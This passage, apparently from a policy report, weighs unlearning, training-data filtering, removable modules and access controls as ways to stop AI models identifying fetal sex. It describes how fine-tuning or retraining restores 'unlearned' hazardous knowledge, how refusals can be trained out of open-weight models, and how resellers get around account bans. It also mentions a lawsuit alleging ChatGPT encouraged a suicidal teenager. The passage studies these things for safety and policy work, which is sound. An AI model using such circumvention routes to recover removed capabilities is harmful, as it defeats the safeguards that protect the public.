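Li and colleagues also looked for hidden knowledge by training a simple classifier to read answers from the activations. It did only slightly better than guessing. An automated attack that extracted answers from the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps got only gibberish from the altered model after 2,500 steps. The Center for AI Safety stated on its web page about the work, *The WMDP Benchmark*, that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge from a model "altogether".

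RMU also removed harmless knowledge of introductory virology and basic computer security from Zephyr-7B. Retaining texts closer to the hazardous subject might have protected this knowledge, but Li and colleagues found that RMU worked better with unrelated texts, which were less likely to reteach the hazardous material. They did not try unlearning chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would justify the damage to the model's general abilities.

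### Whether the knowledge is gone

Later tests suggest that unlearning mostly hides knowledge. Fine-tuning an RMU model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026). In another experiment, cited in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), retraining recovered more than 88 percent of the knowledge. Since unrelated examples can be enough, a company could undo the unlearning by accident while fine-tuning a model on its own documents.

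*Erase or Hide?* (2025) offers the explanation that unlearning can create neurons that suppress the display of knowledge but leave the knowledge intact. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that fine-tuning on unrelated material moved the weights back along nearly the same line they had followed during erasure. Random drift would not explain this, so the later training seems to have reversed the erasure itself.

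*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that the fine-tuning in these tests may itself teach the model the forbidden material, so a good score afterwards does not prove that the knowledge was there all along. This objection is weaker when the fine-tuning data are unrelated to the subject. It would hardly matter for a ban on fetal sex determination, because a model that relearns the skill quickly is as useful to a clinic as one that never lost it.

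Newer methods get better scores. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reported lower accuracy than RMU on the hazardous questions and slightly higher general knowledge on two models. But low accuracy is weak evidence that a capability has been removed. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found that a model trained to sort inputs into classes could score 0 percent on a forgotten class and still be fully restorable. A regulator who only asked a model questions could therefore approve one that still had the skill. A proper inspection would have to include an attempt to retrain the model.

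### Filtering the training data

Developers filter training data in the hope that the model never learns the skill. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained text models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents on dangerous biology. Their filter sent each document containing at least two words from a blocklist to a small classifier, which determined whether to discard it. The classifier used about 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the blocklist had flagged, 8 to 9 percent of the total.

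The filtered models did much worse on hazardous biology and showed no clear loss of other abilities. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text. Earlier defences had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge.

However, the filtered models did well when they were given a passage containing the answer. Adding a defence after training blocked this, but no combination withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage. O'Brien has warned in a forum post that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and will not hold up as they become more capable.

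Anthropic's results were more modest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, scored documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They discarded those above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. Its score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Since guessing scores 25 percent, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

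(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

The model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, science, code or prose. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the hazardous knowledge. They also found that the classifier that was most accurate on AI-written test documents gave worse results when they added it to the real filter, and the model's hazardous knowledge rose slightly.

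Filtering whole documents also discards useful text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. This is a closer parallel to removing knowledge of fetal sex determination than removing weapons knowledge is, because the unwanted subject is so close to a wanted one. After filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams. It lost a little knowledge of biology but kept its knowledge of other sciences.

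A model trained without the medical tokens needed 13 times as much text to relearn medicine as one that had been trained on them and then made to unlearn medicine with RMU. Rathi and Radford could also train the filtered model to refuse medical questions, but it was poor at distinguishing medical topics. A developer who filtered out all obstetrics would therefore probably struggle to make the model refuse questions about fetal sex but answer those about the placenta.

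### Skills that a developer can delete

Filters depend on accurate labels, which are hard to get. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98 percent of hazardous biology documents only by flagging more harmless documents than hazardous ones. They propose a method that tolerates labeling errors better.

Shilov and colleagues reserved a small share of the weights in a 254-million-parameter model for biology and trained the model on Wikipedia. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, the training program switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles could change every weight. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

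Once the reserved weights have specialised in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also tends to change them more than it changes the other weights. In a separate test with Spanish as the unwanted skill, the rest of the model learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000.

The biology model and a model trained with strict data filtering each took 350 steps of fine-tuning to recover, compared with 50 for one unlearned with RMU. The method made training on general knowledge about 5 to 6 percent less efficient. The models were tiny by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues treat the result as a proof of concept.

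In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) scaled the approach up to 5 billion parameters. They gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language each its own removable module. One training run could then produce versions with different modules switched on, at a fifth of the cost of training five filtered models. When half of the labels were missing, a model trained on filtered data was about as good at the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model 85 percent of the way through training. With removable modules, that figure fell to 60 percent. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting such modules before releasing a model's weights.

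Both methods have to start when the model is first trained. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to finished models that have many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. They copied the experts that the model relied on most for hazardous text compared with general text. They then trained the copies on hazardous text and the original experts on general text. After training, they deleted the copies and used a little RMU to clean up what remained.

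On Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, this method cut the score on hazardous biology to 32.4 percent, and further fine-tuning on ordinary data raised it to 42.8. With RMU alone, the same fine-tuning raised the score from 44.1 to 78.3 percent, close to the original model's 83.2. But in Jin and colleagues' procedure, the developer reattaches the extra experts for the further fine-tuning and deletes them again afterwards, so the experts can absorb some of the hazardous knowledge that returns. Someone who downloaded the public version would not have these experts, so the removal might be less durable if they fine-tuned the model.

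### How well these methods suit fetal sex

The skill of identifying fetal sex overlaps heavily with lawful ones. A model that checks fetal anatomy has to find small structures in a noisy image and compare them with what is normal, and identifying the sex takes only a little more knowledge. Developers could remove too little and leave the skill in place, or remove so much that the model gets worse at noticing abnormalities in the same part of the body. RMU damaged models' knowledge of introductory virology, which suggests that removing too much is a real risk. Roland and colleagues concede that clean separation may be impossible by any method when skills overlap substantially.

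A model that had completely lost the skill also could not help a doctor who needed to know the sex to diagnose a sex-linked disease. Removing the skill is stricter in this respect than the PCPNDT Act, which makes an exception for such cases.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) argues that a model can keep a high score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, while losing safe, expert-level knowledge closely related to the removed subject. It adds questions to test this "boundary knowledge". A developer who removed a model's ability to determine fetal sex would need similar questions, with images, about nearby organs and lawful diagnoses.

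The skill would also be easy to teach again. Kaplan and colleagues' program learned it from 671 images. If a vision-language model turned each image into 1,000 tokens, the full set would be about 0.67 million tokens, roughly 1/450 of the amount of training text that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted. Training on every image ten times would raise that to about 1/45. The comparison is rough, because Kaplan and colleagues built their program for this one task and tested it on unusually good images.

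O'Brien and colleagues hope that attackers will struggle to obtain good training data, since the expert-written WMDP material was so expensive. Good training data is much easier to obtain for fetal sex, because the right answer for each scan is either "male" or "female", and hospitals record it at birth.

### From text to images

*Deep Ignorance* tested only text models, and its results may not carry over to a visual skill. Nobody seems to have tested the method on fetal scans, so this is partly inference. Hazardous biology consists of many separate facts and procedures, and someone who restores a few of them still lacks the rest. Fetal sex is a single distinction, so a model that relearns it from some scans can apply it to others. A model trained on ordinary medical images would also keep most of the visual abilities it needs. *Suppression or Deletion* found that even retraining left features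 from the original training in place, which supports this concern.

Filtering images is harder too, because a scan without a caption has no text to check against a word list. A developer could use masking software like Borundiya and colleagues' to cover the relevant part of every fetal image before training. This would resemble Rathi and Radford's removal of individual tokens, and the rest of the image would remain useful. But masking software misses some images, and a model could learn from those.

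*One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) tested whether unlearning from text in vision-language models carries over to images. It sometimes carried over strongly, but changing how the text looked could easily bring the knowledge back. Concentrating the unlearning on the parts of the model that mattered most helped considerably. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds that these models store information in several connected parts, so ordinary questions may make the removal look more complete than it is.

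*Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports the most encouraging result. After a model was retrained on 20 percent of the forgotten visual data, its accuracy on the forgotten material rose only from 29.3 to 30.6 percent. This strong resistance to relearning might not hold for fetal sex, where a fifth of the images could be enough to teach the whole distinction, but the result is a reason to test visual unlearning before dismissing it.

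### Whether removal is worth it

The main argument for removal is that, unlike the other safeguards, it can still work in an open-weight model after someone has trained away the refusals. It also does not require the developer to monitor users, know which country they are in or run a safeguard classifier. If removal left the model's other abilities intact, it would also avoid over-refusal on other questions about scans.

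Removing the capability would take it away from everyone, including parents in South Korea and doctors in India with a lawful reason to know. Surden's rule of thumb was to restrain only the conduct known to be harmful, whereas removal takes away an ability that most people may lawfully use.

For biological weapons, a developer can justify making a model much less useful for a small gain in safety, because few people need detailed knowledge of how to make the weapons and one attack could kill a great many people. Even stopping nine out of ten attempts to start a pandemic would still leave a disaster. The harm from fetal sex determination, by contrast, builds up over many separate decisions. This weakens the case for a worldwide restriction, but it also means that an imperfect one could help, since stopping nine out of ten disclosures would prevent most of the harm.

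Removal would probably stop far fewer than nine out of ten, however. One person could retrain a model and sell copies to many illegal clinics, and a clinic with purpose-built software would not need a general-purpose model. Removal would most affect couples who run a downloaded model themselves and do not know how to retrain it, and there are probably few of them. On present evidence, stopping them seems too small a benefit to justify the loss to lawful users everywhere.

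A government with a ban might judge this differently. China forbids disclosure of fetal sex and could require its own developers, including Alibaba, to remove the capability before they publish a model. Users abroad would lose the capability because of a law that does not apply to them, while anyone with an older copy of the model could keep using it.

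## Limiting who may use a model, from 2024

Developers can also leave a capability in a model and restrict who gets to use it. India already treats ultrasound this way, since a clinic has to register before it can buy a scanner. AI companies use four main kinds of restriction:

| Restriction | Who checks | What they check | What a violator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified access | The provider, sometimes with a government | Identity, employer, qualifications and purpose | The extra capability |
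| Limits by country | The provider | Location, payment details, company ownership | The account |
| Monitoring and bans | The provider's software and staff | What users ask and what the model answers | Some or all use of the account |
| Withholding the weights | The developer | Who can reach the computers that store them | A thief risks prosecution |

### Verified access

Verified access is most developed in cybersecurity and biology, where the same skill can help an attacker or a defender. Anthropic sells one underlying model as two products. Any paying customer can use Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, but its safeguards pass many biology and cybersecurity questions to weaker models. Organisations must apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer of these restrictions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* directs security teams to one verification programme and life scientists to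 another.

The security programme used to have a single level of access. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced it with three, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating attacks, confirming and fixing weaknesses | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
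| Red Team | Authorised test attacks | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration number and describes its security work. The Red Team tier requires much more. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, public information about its services and recent evidence of work for a client. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government.

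OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak Access, formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber, with tiers named Blue and Red, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. Individuals must have their government ID checked. Since September 2026 they have also had to sign in with a physical security key or return to the ordinary level of access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

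OpenAI has a separate restricted model for biology, GPT-Rosalind. Academic labs at US universities and companies with a business agreement can request it, but buying a subscription is not enough, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. When OpenAI launched the model in April, it reserved it for organisations that work on human health, do legitimate research and have strong security, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

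Neither company seems to have a programme of this kind for medical images. A programme for fetal scans could let an Indian doctor use the model to investigate a sex-linked disease while the model refused everyone else. The model would also not have to rely on a user's claim to be a radiologist.

But the doctor with the blue pen would pass every check in such a programme. He was presumably licensed, worked at a scan centre and had lawful reasons to scan pregnant women. Verification is much better at showing who a user is than why they are asking. It would keep out unqualified operators and parents, but the doctors it let in could already read a scan without a model.

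### A licence from a private company

These programmes resemble professional licensing because applicants prove their identity and competence, get permission to do something dangerous, and can lose it for misconduct. The companies also rely on existing professional bodies, since Anthropic accepts certificates that other organisations issue.

The biggest difference is who makes the decision. A medical council does not sell scanners, whereas an AI company earns money from the customers it vets. That could make it too lenient with a large customer, or too strict with a small one whose fees would not cover the cost of a scandal. Governments are involved mostly in testing the models. OpenAI's *Accelerating cyber defense ecosystem* reports that the company gave US and British government institutes access to one of its security models to test its abilities and safeguards, but such tests do not show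 whether OpenAI is admitting the right customers.

A doctor owes a duty of care to patients, who can sue or complain to the medical council, while a verified user's duties are mainly to the provider. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research*, a customer must cover what OpenAI owes to third parties if someone misuses the customer's access. OpenAI can change these terms by posting a new version.

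An applicant whom Anthropic rejects may reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence. The programme's page describes no appeal to anyone else. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. By comparison, a clinic that loses its registration under the PCPNDT Act has 30 days to appeal to the government. Appeals matter because mistakes are likely. Anthropic warns approved users that the safeguards may still block work they are allowed to do.

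Someone who loses verified access can still use the ordinary model and apply to a competitor, and AI companies seem to have no shared register of people whose access they have revoked. A wrong decision is therefore less harmful than the wrongful loss of a medical licence, but the threat of losing access is also a weaker deterrent. If nearly all security work or medicine came to depend on two or three companies' models, losing access could end a career, and the lack of an appeal would be much harder to defend.

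### Limits by country

Providers also decide which countries to serve. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking developers in countries it did not support, including China, from connecting their software to its models. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its limits to companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries, wherever those companies operate.

Limits of this kind keep a whole model out of a country, whereas a ban on fetal sex determination only requires the model to withhold one fact. India could threaten to block a provider whose model revealed fetal sex. Carrying out the threat would also cut off everyone who uses the model for other purposes, so it would be a highly disproportionate way to enforce one provision of the PCPNDT Act.

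In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it feared that people could get around the models' safeguards. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that the company withdrew both models from everyone because it had no immediate way to verify users' identities.

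Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. At the end of June, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

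India's ban would be easier to apply than the American order in one respect. The ban depends mainly on where the act takes place, not on citizenship, which a network address does not reveal.

### Monitoring and account bans

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids people to use Claude to break the law where they are. A couple in India who asked Claude for the sex of their fetus would probably violate this rule, even though the policy does not mention fetal sex. Penalties range from a warning to slower or limited service to loss of the account. Anthropic keeps conversations with Fable models for 30 days by default to check them for misuse.

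The policy also makes some users rely on licensed professionals. A company that uses Claude to interpret patients' test results for a diagnosis must have a qualified person review the advice before patients receive it, and that person needs a licence if the law requires one for the work. The company must also tell patients that it used AI. These requirements seem aimed at businesses that pass advice on to others. It is much less clear that they cover parents who upload their own scan, or that a fetus's sex counts as a diagnosis.

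An ordinary user loses very little from a ban if another provider will give them an account. Anthropic forbids banned users from returning under a different account, but it can enforce this only if it recognises them. Checking every user's identity would help it do so. According to Techzine, Anthropic's revised privacy policy would allow such checks on consumers, though not on business customers, and the company could store a scan of the person's ID, a photo or video, and facial measurements.

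An identity check would have a serious drawback for pregnant women in India, because it would attach a name to every question about a scan. That might deter some couples from asking, and also a woman who is worried about a measurement in her report, especially if she doesn't know exactly what the law forbids.

### Resold access and open models

All these checks rely on the user being the provider's customer. Resellers open accounts and pass other people's questions through them, so the provider may see one ordinary business in a permitted country instead of hundreds of strangers, some of whom it has already banned. If it closes the account, the reseller can try to open another. Anthropic prohibits unauthorised resale, but people who buy from a reseller have not agreed to Anthropic's policy and have no account that it can close.

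Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that cyberattacks using AI had risen markedly since September. The attackers were using freely available hacking tools "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). An API lets a customer's software use a hosted model. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) had reported in July that underground markets were also selling altered models.

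The NCSC did not say what share of attackers used each route, but its findings show that criminals have workable alternatives to an ordinary account. That is enough to worry a government whose ban concerns a much simpler task. The findings do not show that access controls have failed to keep the most dangerous skills from criminals, because the NCSC found that the tools gave attackers no new abilities, only more speed and persistence at a lower cost.

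Providers may also underestimate the problem, because each one can monitor only its own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that capable attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid monitoring. If an illegal scan network did the same, a provider would record less misuse even though the number of disclosures stayed the same.

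Withholding the weights is the only one of the four restrictions that keeps a model off private computers. A restrictive licence is much weaker. In September 2024 Meta published versions of Llama 3.2 that could read images, under a licence that gave no rights to people or companies based in the European Union. Meta could sue a European company for using them, but the files still run on computers in Europe.

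### How long the delay lasts

Withholding the weights of the best models delays wider access to their capabilities until someone publishes an equally good model. In *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025 it estimated an average lag of about three months, using an index that combines many tests. At the end of 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were still some months behind.

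In cybersecurity, even a few months of early access to a model can help defenders a lot, because they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have an equally good one. Each new generation of models gives them another head start. Anthropic used this approach in Project Glasswing, which gave organisations responsible for critical software early access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

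A delay offers no such advantage with fetal scans, because nobody can use the extra months to make the image harder to read. Once an open-weight model can identify the sex reliably, old copies will remain just as useful to an illegal clinic even after better models appear. If every provider of hosted models refused all such requests, and open-weight models caught up after 3 to 12 months, roughly 6 to 23 million children would be born in India in that time, at 23 million births a year. By comparison, the PCPNDT Act has been in force for 30 years.

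Even that may be too optimistic, because open models can lag behind the best hosted ones in general ability without lagging in one narrow skill. Someone can fine-tune an older open-weight model on fetal scans, as Alasmawi and colleagues did, without waiting for open models to catch up in everything else.

Controls on hosted models could still have some effect after that, because most people use whatever app is already on their phone, and running a large model privately takes equipment and some skill. A couple who are just curious might give up after a refusal, but an illegal clinic would have good reason to pay someone to set up the software.

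### Utah lets AI prescribe

Some US states have instead brought AI under the rules for licensed professions. Utah has gone furthest in letting AI do a professional's work. A 2024 law created a state office that can sign agreements with AI companies to temporarily relax particular rules while the state monitors the results.

Under one agreement, announced in January 2026, an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs for people with chronic conditions. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI could act without them.

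The second pilot began on 5 October 2026 and lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that supervision has three stages:

1. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
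2. Up to the 500th patient, a doctor reviews each decision afterwards.
3. After that, a doctor checks a sample every week.

The early stages can catch common mistakes but not rare ones. If doctors find no serious errors in n cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about

3 ÷ n,

with 95% confidence. A perfect record would therefore leave a possible error rate of 3 percent after 100 patients, 1.2 percent after 250 and 0.6 percent after 500. For acne creams this is probably acceptable, since a bad choice will usually irritate the skin and the patient can stop using it. For a program that looks for heart defects in a fetus, a 3 percent rate of serious errors would be far too high, and the state would need many more reviewed cases before it let doctors step back.

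In Utah's pilots, unlike in Anthropic's or OpenAI's verification programmes, a public body sets the conditions and can end the arrangement. A known company is responsible for each AI, and doctors examine its decisions. This is practical because each AI has a narrow task. The state would find it much harder to supervise a general-purpose model this way, because people in Utah can ask one about acne and thousands of other conditions without entering any pilot.

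### Laws on chatbots that give professional advice

Other states have restricted what chatbots may do, mostly in mental health. These three laws are in different forms:

| State | What the law forbids | Enforcement | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Offering AI designed to provide mental health care | Fines of up to $15,000 | July 2025 |
| Illinois | Providing therapy through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | Fines of up to $10,000 per violation | August 2025 |
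| California | AI that implies its health advice comes from a licensed person | Professional licensing boards | January 2026 |

In Illinois, therapists may still use AI for paperwork and, with some conditions, for tasks such as analysing notes. They may not let it talk to clients as a therapist or make treatment decisions on its own. The law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so whether it covers a product depends largely on how the company describes that product. A general-purpose chatbot that never calls itself a therapist may be outside the law even if people tell it the same things they would tell a therapist.

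New York's Senate Bill 7263, introduced in 2025, took a broader approach. It proposed making a chatbot's owner liable if the chatbot gave substantive advice that only a licensed person could lawfully give, in fields including medicine and law. Users could sue for their losses, and the owner would still be liable even after telling them that they were talking to a machine.

Legal advice has the longest history, because states applied their rules on practising law without a licence to software long before chatbots. In 1999 a federal court in Texas barred the sale of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people write wills and contracts, ruling that it amounted to practising law. Within months the state legislature allowed such programs if they carried a clear statement that they were no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court then lifted the ban.

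### Whether these laws protect patients or professions

Critics of licensing see such laws as a way for professions to keep out cheaper competitors, and they have good evidence that this happens. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), the US Supreme Court considered a board that had ordered people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. Practising dentists held six of its eight seats. Most of the dentists' complaints that led to the case were about the newcomers' low prices, and few were about harm to customers. The court held that the board could not claim immunity from competition law unless the state actively supervised it.

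A ban on chatbot therapy could also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Someone who cannot afford a therapist, or would have to wait several months for one, may have to choose between a chatbot and no help. In that case, comparing the chatbot with a good therapist makes the ban look more useful than it is.

Supporters reply that a licence gives patients someone to hold responsible. A therapist who encourages a suicidal patient can lose the right to practise. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. ChatGPT had no licence to revoke, so their main recourse was suing a very large company. Patients also can't easily judge advice for themselves, which is the usual reason for licensing doctors.

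The objection seems much stronger against Illinois's law than against California's. California's only forbids giving a false impression of where advice comes from, so people can still get the advice. Illinois's reserves a whole service for licensed people, which is harder to justify without evidence that the AI does worse than the help its users would otherwise get. Utah's pilots can produce such evidence, at least for the drugs they cover.

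This objection applies less to a ban on fetal sex determination, because the ban also forbids doctors to sell the information. Only Indian doctors who already break the law would gain much from stopping a chatbot that identified the sex, since they would lose customers to it. Licensing laws for chatbots also work mainly against companies that offer a service to the public. Illinois can fine the seller of a therapy app, but it has nobody to fine when a person downloads a model and talks to it at home.
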